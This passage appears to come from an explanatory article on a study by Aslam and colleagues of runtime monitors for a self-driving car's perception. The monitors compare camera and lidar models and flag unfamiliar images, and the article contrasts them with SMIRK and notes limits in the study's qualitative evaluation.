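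A second monitor looks for unfamiliar camera images. It is meant to switch the vehicle to a simpler perception system that groups lidar points and classifies each group by shape, such as a rectangle for a car or a cylinder for a pedestrian. Both monitors also start recording data when they raise an alarm.

Comparing models can catch mistakes on ordinary-looking input that an OOD detector would accept, and it does not require a list of hazards or a boundary around familiar images. SMIRK has two sensors but does not compare them to catch mistakes. If its radar reports an object and YOLOv5 finds no pedestrian, SMIRK does nothing.

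As with an ensemble, the comparison fails when both models make the same mistake. If each model independently misses 5% of obstacles, both miss only 0.25%. If one model also misses half of the obstacles that the other misses, the figure rises to 2.5%. A camera and a lidar should share fewer mistakes than two camera networks, but both might still miss a low grey object.

Aslam and colleagues fitted the sensors to a Volkswagen ID.3 and tested each monitor in a car park. To test the monitor that compares the camera and lidar models, they stuck a poster of a car on a box. The camera model classified it as a truck and the lidar model did not classify it as a vehicle, so the monitor stopped the car. When two models disagree, at least one is wrong, but the monitor cannot tell which. The full design uses a majority vote, which needs at least three models.

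Aslam and colleagues tested the other monitor by having a person lie down in the car's path. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, stopped the car and recorded the scene. An alarm from SMIRK's OOD detector would instead have cancelled braking. After they retrained the perception model on the recording, it recognised the person in a repeat test and the monitor raised no alarm. The repeat test shows that the model learned the recorded scene, but not that it would recognise other people lying on other roads. The paper also does not report whether the car then braked for the person without the monitor's alarm.

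Aslam and colleagues call their evaluation qualitative and give no rates of misses or false alarms, although the paper's abstract describes "extensive vehicle testing". They did not test the two monitors together or validate the switch to the simpler perception system, but they plan to do both on public roads.
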